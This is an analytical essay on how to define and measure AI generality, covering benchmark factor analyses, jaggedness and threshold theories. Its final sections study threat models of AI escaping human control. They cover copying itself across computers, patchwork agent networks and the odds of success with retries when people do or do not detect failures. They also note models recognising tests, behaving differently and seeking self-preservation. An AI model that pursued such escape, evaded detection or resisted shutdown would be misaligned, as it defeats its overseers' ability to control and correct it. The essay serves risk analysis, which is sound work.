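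Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or cannot see everything, and showed that it holds with a much smaller set of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, objected to the requirement that the agent do well at every goal. They proved that any imperfect agent that considers only its current situation and goal falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Small errors multiply, so an agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal one to succeed at each of 500 independent steps is less than 1% as likely to complete all of them.

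Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of single steps that a whole plan may depend on, such as logging in to a website. Their main algorithm compares the agent's choices with the true probability, which the tester must already know. The original experiments also suggest that the theorem's result can hold even when an agent fails at some goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 situations and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still extract a fairly accurate model from them as long as they did well on average.

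The two theorems together imply that adapting to changed conditions requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows that running fans and sound parts go together after each of its actions. It needs to know which causes the other only when somebody else interferes with the fans. An agent can therefore have great breadth in its usual environment but lack the knowledge to be robust outside it. Even an agent with this knowledge may pursue the wrong goal, which is a separate problem.

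### How large a shift breaks a claim to generality

Majumdar studied changes in how often each task comes up and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In this framework, a general system must, among other things, pass a minimum share of tasks drawn from a stated distribution. Majumdar proves that if a system fails at least one task, shifting some probability onto that task drops the system below the minimum, and concludes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can destroy a claim to generality.

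A numerical example shows that this goes too far. Suppose a system passes 99% of tasks and needs 95% to qualify. If 10% of the probability moves from tasks it passes to tasks it fails, its success rate falls to 89% and it no longer qualifies. But a shift of less than 4% cannot bring it below 95%. The theorem requires a shift larger than the share of failures the definition allows, which is 5% here, so "arbitrarily small" is correct only if the definition allows almost no failures.

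The loss of generality is sudden because the definition sets a pass mark at 95%. The success rate itself falls steadily through that mark, by one percentage point for each 1% of probability that moves.

Majumdar is right that making a system better does not remove the problem. Raising its success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the shift in tasks it can withstand only from 4% to 4.9%. An opponent who controls which tasks come up can cause a much larger shift. KataGo's adversary steered nearly every game into the same kind of position, so the rarity of such positions in ordinary play hardly mattered.

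### Which claims survive

Majumdar's argument implies that any claim that a system is general must specify a distribution of tasks and a pass mark. For example, one could claim that a system passes at least 95% of the tasks in a distribution, even if up to 4% of the distribution's probability moves. A tester can check this claim by measuring the success rate on the original distribution.

Claims about regret can hold under some much larger shifts. If 10% of the probability moves to tasks that no agent could do, the success rate falls to 89%, but regret does not rise, because the best possible agent would fail those tasks too. A standard based on regret therefore distinguishes a drop in success caused by harder tasks from one caused by a worse agent.

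We can sometimes compare how general two systems are without specifying an exact distribution of tasks. Suppose a chatbot succeeds at 10% of chess tasks and 90% of everything else, while Deep Blue succeeds at all chess tasks and nothing else. The chatbot has the higher average unless chess makes up at least half of all tasks. So people who weight tasks very differently can still agree that the chatbot is more general.

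## Whether breadth, transfer and robustness come together

A definition that requires breadth, transfer and robustness is most useful if the three usually occur together. A tester could then measure one and expect the other two. If they often occur separately, a system might have two of them for years without the third, and calling it "general" or "not general" would not show which one it lacked.

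### A common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it. Researchers now look for the same pattern in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. They look for the weighted total of the benchmark scores that captures as much as possible of the variance (how much scores differ) between models. If one total captures most of the variance, the models differ mainly along one dimension, called the common factor.

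In people, the factor typically captures 40–60% of the variance, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). The share is often higher in AI models. Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found about 66% in a 2024 study of 591 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The most careful of these analyses is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which fixed its hypotheses in advance and used scores from July 2026. Across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, the first component captured 79%, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The last two studies both took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had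 used separate data.

Part of the common factor reflects differences in release date. Newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will tend to correlate if the sample runs from 2019 to 2026. Epoch AI, which found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate that fall precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 33 points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment for 19 models and five benchmarks, and the factor's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%. A large common factor therefore seems to remain among models of the same age.

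Krakauer nevertheless suspects that the factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the later group contains only four models, too few to support a trend, and Zhu still found one dominant factor in a much larger sample two years later.

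The factor is useful for prediction. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, withheld each in turn, and predicted the models' scores on it from the other 11. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, but this advantage disappeared under another family of statistical methods, which fitted the data less well. A model's average score therefore provides most, but probably not all, of the leaderboard's information about how the model will score on the next test.

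### Why a common factor does not prove a common mechanism

New phones tend to have better cameras and better batteries than old ones. Across a few hundred phones, camera quality and battery quality would correlate strongly, and a statistician could extract a factor for "general phone quality". But no single component produces both. Manufacturers improve the camera and the battery separately, because customers want both.

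Psychologists have the same dispute about *g*. Krakauer separates the statistical regularity, which almost everyone accepts, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Critics of that claim have shown that the regularity would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers pay to improve each one because customers demand them all. Transfer to tasks that nobody trained the model for should therefore occur in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

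There is some evidence for the contingent world, but it is weak. After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller dimension, on which models score high if they are good at operating computers but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this apparently did not also make the models exceptional at mathematics. However, the second dimension was only borderline statistically significant.

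Krakauer also removed the common factor and found that the residual scores on the five benchmarks were mostly negatively correlated, at −0.24 on average. Much of this comes from the arithmetic rather than from specialised abilities competing with one another. Subtracting a total that weights five tests about equally leaves each model with residuals that add up to roughly zero, so a surplus on one test means a deficit on others. If the residuals vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (+0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (+0.53), which hints at separate groups of skills.

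The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who propose a different way of testing, points out that factor analysis is also limited because it detects only abilities in which the models differ. If no model in the sample can remember last week's work, memory will not appear as a factor, however much it matters, and neither will spelling if all of them can spell. The team argues that this helps to explain why studies of language models have disagreed about whether there are one, two or three factors.

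### Learning and robustness do not simply follow breadth

Most of these benchmarks test skills that a model already has. The common factor is therefore evidence that different kinds of breadth go together, but it doesn't show whether broad systems also learn new skills well or keep performing well when conditions change.

AI models became broadly capable before they could learn well from experience. By July 2026 the leading models could write software, answer graduate-level questions and pass professional tests. Yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little evidence that they learned from experience when researchers had them play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. The first models to improve substantially with practice at a board game appeared only later that year, as results on Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 showed. A few systems now have both properties, but for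 years a definition based on breadth would have classified the same chatbot differently from one based on transfer.

Robustness is even more loosely connected. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on tests of agents (models that act through software tools). More capable models tended to be better at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material they read, which supports the idea that these properties come together. A safety score from a test of harmful requests showed the opposite pattern. The study found no common factor distinguishable from what random data would produce, but with only 18 models it could have missed a real one.

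New test cases can also show how well a skill generalizes. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, reports a score of 100%. Because those older vulnerabilities might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI also built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new cases may be harder, so the drop isn't an exact measure of brittleness, but it does show that a perfect score guarantees little about new cases of the same kind of task. KataGo had already shown that a narrow system can be superhuman without being robust.

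### How uneven the models of 2026 are

The case against a single underlying ability usually starts from jaggedness. Ethan Mollick and colleagues coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe AI strengths and weaknesses that people cannot predict from how hard a task seems. In *The Shape of AI*, from his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that the description still holds, citing models that are good at very hard mathematics but bad at fairly simple visual puzzles.

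Some examples offered as jaggedness show brittleness instead. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant and the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when a problem contained such a detail. The detail changes the wording but not the task, so these models lacked robustness, however broad their abilities were.

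Astra's published results include 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. These percentages are not on one scale, so the 56-point gap, however jagged it makes Astra look, does not by itself show whether Astra is better at mathematics than at office work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. A test's designers can also lower everyone's score by adding harder questions.

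Rankings avoid this problem. If one model scores higher than another on the first test but lower on the second, stretching either scale cannot remove the reversal. The scores below are percentages from the same OpenAI announcement, and newer models have since appeared.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 73.2 | – |
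| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4 | 18.1 | 17.4 | 26.9 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2 | – | 63.8 | 63.6 | – |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.1 | 72.7 | 69.9 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 57.9 | 37.3 | 44.5 | 52.6 | 19.1 |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 come from the same company, yet Fable 5 leads by almost 15 points in mathematics and trails by almost ten on AutomationBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash matches the best models on one programming test and is far behind all of them on the other. Astra leads on four of the five tests but comes last of the three models listed on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of the smaller reversals in rank may be noise or differences in harness, but the large ones are hard to explain if models differ only in how much of a single ability they have.

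A model can be jagged, performing much better on some tasks than others, even if only one to three underlying abilities explain how models differ from one another. The ADeLe Team therefore goes too far in calling it inconsistent to accept both. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a mathematics test and 10, 25 and 40 on a test of office work. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one factor captures every difference between the models, yet each model does much worse at office work. All the models could be jagged in the same places, for example because their developers used similar training data.

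### Profiles instead of a single score

A tester needs a shared scale of difficulty to compare a model's abilities with one another. Microsoft's *ADeLe* ("AI Evaluation with Demand Levels") provides one by rating each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, such as attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. An Olympiad proof, for example, demands much more quantitative reasoning than a simple sum. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time.

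The resulting profile can show why a model fails a task. If a model scores 4 for quantitative reasoning and 2 for medical knowledge, it will probably fail a question about drug doses that requires 3 for reasoning and 4 for medical knowledge, and more training in mathematics won't help. The researchers used such profiles to predict whether models like GPT-4o would succeed on individual new tasks, with about 88% accuracy.

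The ADeLe Team also checked whether the predictions hold up on kinds of task that the method had not seen. They measured how often the method gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. For GPT-4o, the score fell only from 0.88 on familiar kinds of task to 0.85 on unfamiliar ones. Abilities measured on some tasks therefore help considerably in predicting performance on others, which would not happen if every task required a separate, unrelated skill.

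Profiles of 15 models were uneven. Newer models generally did better than older ones, but not on every ability, and models trained to reason gained most in logic, learning, abstraction and social inference. The researchers chose the number 18 in advance, so it isn't evidence that models have 18 separate faculties. The profiled models are now old. The strongest was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and a profile of Astra would show much more directly how uneven current systems are.

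### Why jaggedness might last

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that the gaps in AI's abilities may not fill in as models improve, although many people expect them to. She claims that abilities will keep arriving at very different times, for reasons that better models don't automatically remove. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and expects it to be disruptive well before then.

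One reason is that some work is easy to check. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems because a computer can mark the answers, but nobody can mark a business strategy until years later. Astra's near-perfect mathematics results fit this explanation. Its score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, another test of software attacks, fits less well, because a computer can also check whether an attack works. Ease of checking therefore seems to help a great deal, but it doesn't seem to be enough to produce a high score.

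Another reason is that some work depends on information that nobody has written down. Toner contrasts a programmer, who can paste a whole codebase into a model, with a colleague who manages research grants through several awkward university websites. Some of the guidance is out of date, and the job depends on knowing who to call. A system built for that office might be useless in another, so this is a problem of transfer as well as breadth.

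Opponents are a third source of unevenness. No one is trying to mislead the AI a scientist uses in a laboratory, but people do try to mislead a company's agent that reads email from strangers, and an army's opponents will certainly try to mislead its AI. A model that is capable but easy to trick will be ready for the laboratory long before it is ready for the company or the army. On this account, a lack of robustness itself produces jaggedness, at least in the work that people can safely hand over.

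Even jobs that people can mostly do by video call may depend on experience with physical objects. Toner doubts that an AI without hands-on practice could advise a colleague over the phone as well as a scientist with decades of laboratory work could. None of the tests that OpenAI listed for Astra involves controlling a robot or a car, so its results are no evidence that it could drive. Waymo's cars do drive, and the AGI Society cites Waymo's comparisons of their crash rates with those of human drivers, but these cars cannot prove theorems.

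The main reply is that AI will soon do AI research and will then fix its remaining weaknesses. Toner allows that this may be right. The figures from 2026 don't settle it. The gap between the scores for mathematics and professional work shrank from 65 points for Sol to 56 for Astra, which could mean that AI's abilities are becoming more even, or could just reflect the ceiling on the mathematics score. Sol had already scored 83% in mathematics, so Astra could score at most 17 points higher, and any gain of more than 17 points in professional work was bound to narrow the gap.

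### Is there a threshold of generality?

All this evidence rests on the assumption that generality is a matter of degree. Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that it is essentially either present or absent. If he is right, uneven scores could mislead, because they might come from systems that are not yet general.

The argument rests on an analogy with Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A machine that falls even slightly short of this requirement can never do some computations. Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar threshold, and that to cross it a system must be able to model any new kind of object and plan with whatever model it has built. People do both when they hear a new board game described and work out a strategy before playing it. They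 also group details into larger units, treating a series of chess moves as an attack or a crowd of traders as a market, which lets them think about a large world with a small working memory.

Ruthenis claimed that the language models of 2023 did neither. On this account, a model contains a huge tree of ready-made methods with blanks to fill in. If someone tells it that an invented word such as "vulpnftj" equals −1, it can do sums with the word because its method for equations has a blank for the variable's name. It can adapt only in ways that its training prepared it for. With enough methods, such a system could imitate general intelligence on almost any problem, and testers would struggle to find one that exposed it.

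Critics first attacked the analogy, arguing that Turing-completeness is a very low bar. Some very simple machines meet it, and ordinary computers met it decades ago without becoming intelligent. Nearly all the differences that matter between computers are in speed, memory and software, not in whether they are Turing-complete. Ruthenis answered that Turing-completeness is only a precondition, and that the missing part is the planning method that exploits it. Critics replied that programmers have combined general-purpose computers with planning methods in many ways, without a sudden leap. They also pointed out that people, who already have general intelligence on this theory, still need years of education to become physicists. This suggests that much of what a mind can do depends on knowledge and resources, which it gains gradually.

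One intermediate position makes steady growth look like a threshold. Suppose each advance a system makes leads to a further advance *r* times as large. An initial advance of size *a* then adds up to

*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … = *a* ÷ (1 − *r*), as long as *r* is below 1.

The total is 2*a* when *r* is 0.5, 5*a* when *r* is 0.8 and 10*a* when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit. The total grows slowly at first and then very quickly, even though *r* rises smoothly and there is no new mechanism.

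If ability grows by degrees, models' scores on tests of new problems should be modest and improve step by step, with progress coming earlier in some fields than in others. If there is a threshold, a system that crosses it should eventually become much more capable in every field. Ruthenis also concluded that no AI, even a specialist, could do truly original mathematics without having the machinery to plan and deceive in the real world.

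In 2023 Ruthenis could cite the absence of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence that language models lacked the essential ingredient, but that evidence no longer holds. AI has since solved famous problems, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous record of 240, and improved a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Either such systems have crossed the threshold, or original results in mathematics do not require crossing it.

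The theory has a problem whether or not Astra has crossed the line. If it has, its scores for professional work don't yet show the broad leap. If it hasn't, the limits of ready-made methods are much wider than they seemed. The sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is the best support for the threshold view, but better harnesses alone greatly raised the score of one unchanged model, so scores can rise suddenly without any change in the model.

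The record of 2026 fits gradual growth better, but it doesn't refute Ruthenis, who allowed for a delay. A general mechanism might be weak when it first forms, and the older methods around it would hide it until it had grown. This makes the theory hard to test from outside, because a model with a weak general mechanism could score the same as a model with none. The disagreement still matters in practice. If generality grows gradually, developers can learn to control strong systems by practising on slightly weaker ones. But if Ruthenis is right, safeguards that work on every model before the threshold may fail on the first one after it.

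## Whether losing control of AI requires general and robust AI

Many people worry about general AI in particular because they think narrow AI could never escape human control. The argument for this view has four steps:

1. To escape human control for good, an AI must succeed in several domains against people who adapt to what it does.
2. In doing so, it will meet situations it never trained on.
3. It therefore needs breadth and robustness.
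4. A narrow or brittle system therefore poses little risk of this kind.

An AI that people were trying to shut down might have to break into computers to copy itself, earn or steal money to pay for the machines it ran on, and persuade people to help it. People would respond by changing passwords, disconnecting data centres and warning one another, so the AI could not rely on what had worked in training.

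A self-driving car shows why the argument is appealing. Such a car might drive better than any person, without supervision, but have no other skills. If it stopped obeying its passengers, its owner could stop charging it, its maker could disable its software and the police could block the road. The car could kill people, but it could not write software, raise money or argue, so it could not stop people from regaining control.

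But driving gives a machine little power over the people who might stop it. A program that could only break into computers would be as narrow as the car but much harder to stop. Krakovna (2015) warned in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* that a general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and noted that ordinary computer viruses already cause serious problems this way. People can contain a virus because it does not respond when they fix the flaw it exploits. A program that kept finding new flaws would be far harder to remove, even though it still did only one kind of thing.

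People can also lose control without any AI defeating them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, from structural risks, which arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. For example, banks, ministries and armies might each hand decisions to specialised AI because their rivals had done so, and then be unable to take those decisions back. The four-step argument does not cover this case, because it applies only to an AI that actively resists control.

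### General ability from narrow services

Even an AI that resists control might not need to be good at everything itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services. Each service performs a limited task, such as translating a text, with limited time and resources. Some services split complicated requests among other services, and some develop new services. If no existing service could do a task, the collection could build one that could. Drexler counted this as general intelligence, which he defined as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.

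He applied the same reasoning to I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. AI research consists of tasks such as designing chips, creating benchmarks and improving training methods, none of which requires a system that can do everything. Specialised systems could take over these tasks one at a time, and research could become extremely fast without any single machine redesigning itself.

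Drexler thought that this way of organising AI would make loss of control easier to avoid. A translation service might know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry to improve its translations, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Acquiring more computers or surviving beyond the job would not help it. Services could also compete with and criticise one another, so the collection would not act like a single agent with a single goal. He still expected serious risks, because services could help malicious people or make dangerous agents easier to build, and he wanted more research on when a collection might start to behave like an agent.

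Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that AI services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that the services would stay separate, because many tasks do not divide neatly. For example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he wrote his comments, and he could not see how several services would share such an impression. It is also more efficient to build abilities that many services need into one system, especially one that can learn a new task without retraining.

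Ngo supported this by pointing to people, the only general intelligence we know, who are single agents with open-ended goals. But the history of technology may be a better guide than evolution, and engineers usually build complicated products from specialised parts.

His other objection was that a collection of services could itself become a dangerous agent. Something has to combine the services for each new task, and a system that could do this well would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. If that system had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Competition would also push people out of decisions. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company has little reason to keep a person in the job, and it might give the AI a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value.

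Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous but thought the pressure to do it would be weak. Strategic decisions rarely have to be made in seconds, people can compare the advice of several systems, and the high stakes give them a reason to make the final decision themselves. His argument seems more convincing for a government planning over years than for a company whose competitors act on AI advice within minutes.

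Language models have since settled part of the dispute in Ngo's favour. A single chatbot now provides many of the specialised services that Drexler had imagined specialised systems providing. In 2023 he acknowledged that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, but he still knew of no persuasive argument for preferring them.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted Drexler's idea to AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that has general intelligence although no single agent does. In their example, one agent plans a financial report and gives the research to a second, which finds news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code to look for trends, and the first writes up the results. Tomašev's group expects costs to encourage such networks, because the strongest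 model is too expensive for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

A safety tester who examined each agent separately would find that none of them was general. The network could become general gradually, or suddenly if someone added a program that was better at dividing up work, and people might not notice either change. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone. Some members might be human, but if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work, the group would still be a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

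A narrow system might buy the skills it lacks in the same way. A program superhuman only at fraud could pay people or other AI systems to do the rest, although it would need to plan well enough to choose the right help. An AI probably does need to succeed in several domains to resist human control, but it can get some of that breadth from others. The claim that narrow systems pose little risk is therefore much more plausible for a system that works alone than for one connected to many others.

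### How reliable an escape attempt must be

The case for robustness assumes that a mistake in an unfamiliar situation would ruin an escape. Suppose an escape plan has 100 steps, all of them must succeed, and the AI has a 99% chance of success at each. Its chance of completing the plan is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An AI that almost never makes a mistake would therefore fail more often than not. But if nobody notices a failure, the AI can try again. Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

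1 − (1 − 0.37)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

The same calculation for other levels of reliability shows how much difference extra attempts make.

| Success at each step | One attempt | Ten attempts | Attempts needed for at least an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 0.03% | About 26,000 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 6% | 117 |
| 99% | 37% | 99% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 90% | Almost 100% | 1 |

Repeated attempts easily make up for slight unreliability, but they can make up for severe unreliability only if each attempt takes very few resources, as might be the case for software that runs in thousands of copies.

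These figures depend on four assumptions:

- One failed step ruins the whole attempt.
- Every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- Nobody notices the failures, or nobody acts on them.

The first assumption often understates the AI's chance of success. If the AI can detect a failed step and redo it once, the chance of failure at each step falls from 1% to 0.01%, and a single attempt at the plan succeeds 99% of the time. Even an AI that is 90% reliable at each step would complete the plan 90% of the time if it could redo each failed step up to twice. But the AI must notice its mistakes, and brittle systems are often bad at this. MYCIN, for example, gave no sign that its cholera prescription was wrong. Some mistakes also cannot be undone, such as sending a revealing message to the wrong person.

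Researchers disagree about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute a person would need to do the task. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 80% of 20-minute tasks.

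In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's risk of failing at each step falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the usual evidence, a graph of success against task length, cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. By the 21st step, the agent has already failed at most of the hard tasks, so most of the remaining tasks are easy. The average failure rate is then about 2.2%, even though the rate within each task has not changed.

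Zhao then tested two openly available models on tasks whose steps a computer could check. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure rises as agents work, and that performance can collapse within as few as 16 steps.

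*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports mixed results from a larger test, with 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula with equal, independent steps predicts 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. The average for all ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%. Some of that difference comes from averaging strong and weak models together. The three best models completed at least 79% of the longest tasks, so results for weaker models may be weak evidence about the systems most likely to escape.

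Assuming that attempts are independent makes the AI look more dangerous than it is. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, a group that tests AI agents, in which repeated attempts at the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. Independent attempts would have done so about 60% of the time. An agent that fails once is therefore likely to fail again for the same reason. For example, suppose an AI always succeeds with 30% of its plans, succeeds half the time with 14% and never succeeds with the rest. A single attempt has a 37% chance of success, but repeating a plan ten times raises that to only 44%. The AI would do better to try ten different plans, which would require some breadth.

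Detection makes an even bigger difference. Suppose attempts are independent again, but people catch half of all failed attempts and then shut the AI down for good. Its chance of escaping within ten attempts falls from 99% to 54%. If people catch 90% of failures, it falls to 39%, barely above its chance with a single attempt. An AI can therefore be fairly unreliable and still escape unless people supervise it closely, in which case it must usually succeed the first time.

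People could also create unfamiliar situations on purpose. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, lost to a weak opponent that had learned to trap it, and defenders might beat a powerful but brittle AI in the same way. But that opponent practised against copies of KataGo that never changed. People trying to stop an AI might have no chance to practise, and they might not find a weakness in time.

### What a dangerous system needs besides generality

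A system with breadth, transfer and robustness might still pose little risk of escaping. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined an argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems in this argument have three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion.
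- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, reasonably accurately, what the systems could achieve by gaining power over people.

The argument has six steps: (1) such systems become possible and affordable to build; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some systems do seek power in this way; (5) their power-seeking grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered; and (6) this is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned a rough probability to each step. Even if every step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, there would be only a 26% chance that all six were true.

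Carlsmith's advanced capability requires less breadth than most definitions of AGI. But it requires much more skill than breadth alone guarantees, because a system could do everything as well as an average adult without outperforming the best scientists or strategists at anything.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds situational awareness, a system's ability to tell that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Such a system could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Some recent models have recognised tests and changed their behaviour, which makes good test results less reassuring.

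The physicist Anthony Aguirre uses a simpler scheme, which other AI safety researchers have adopted. It defines AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (a broad scope) and intelligence (skill at tasks). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has intelligence but little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawn mower has only autonomy, and an excellent self-driving car has autonomy and intelligence. On this account, systems with all three properties are the hardest to control.

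Under the scheme, developers can also make a system safer by limiting its autonomy, generality, or intelligence. They can confine it to a closed computing environment, remove dangerous knowledge, or use a weaker model when the task doesn't need a strong one. But the scheme understates the risk from systems that lack only generality. The self-driving car and a program that breaks into computers without supervision could both be autonomous and intelligent but not general, yet the program would be much harder to stop.

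Carlsmith's list and Aguirre's overlap only partly with breadth, transfer and robustness.

| Requirement | Do breadth, transfer and robustness provide it? |
|---|---|
| Skill in areas that bring power | Partly. A broad system may cover these areas but not be good enough at them. |
| Planning | Partly. A system that can reach many goals over many steps needs to know how its actions change the world, but people may supply the goals. |
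| Strategic awareness | Partly. Knowing how the world works need not include knowing how to gain power over people. |
| Autonomy | No. A system can wait for instructions before every action. |
| Generality | Yes, if it means breadth. |
| Intelligence | Partly. Transfer helps a system to acquire skills, but does not guarantee that they will be exceptional. |

### Goals, autonomy and access

The most important gap is that breadth, transfer and robustness describe what a system can do, but not what it will try to do. An agent could achieve any goal that people gave it and do nothing when they gave it none. Krakovna argued that an advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources whatever its goal, because it can't achieve anything if it is switched off, and more computers help with almost any goal. Knowing what people value would not necessarily prevent this, just as people who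 understand that evolution shaped them to survive and reproduce still eat sugar that harms their health.

Drexler replied that this reasoning applies mainly to open-ended goals. A system that must translate one document by noon would waste time if it first tried to take over a data centre. This is a strong objection to the claim that every intelligent system will seek power. The objection is weaker if developers give systems goals with no natural end, such as making a company as profitable as possible, or if a system acquires an unintended goal through goal misgeneralisation. People can also give systems harmful goals, but that is misuse rather than loss of control.

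Autonomy depends partly on how people use a system. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ask whether a system runs for long periods without a reset. A system that does has more time to meet unfamiliar conditions, drift from its intended behaviour and carry out a long plan that its operator has overlooked. It would be much harder for a chatbot that starts afresh in every conversation to pursue a plan for months, even with the same model.

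Access can matter just as much. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also ask whether a system can change its own code, add new ways to send and receive information, or control physical equipment, and whether an operator can interrupt it. Suppose a company uses the same model to answer staff questions, without any tools, and to manage its servers, with an administrator's password. The model is equally general in both uses, but only the second gives it an obvious way to copy itself or switch off the software that monitors it.

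Some abilities can make a system both safer and more dangerous. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a system that understands people's beliefs and intentions can better anticipate how its actions will affect them, but may also be better at deceiving them. A system that knows its own limits may ask for help before making a serious mistake, although the same knowledge could help it choose plans it can carry out. A system with these abilities would score higher on a measure of generality, but the score would not show how the system would use them.

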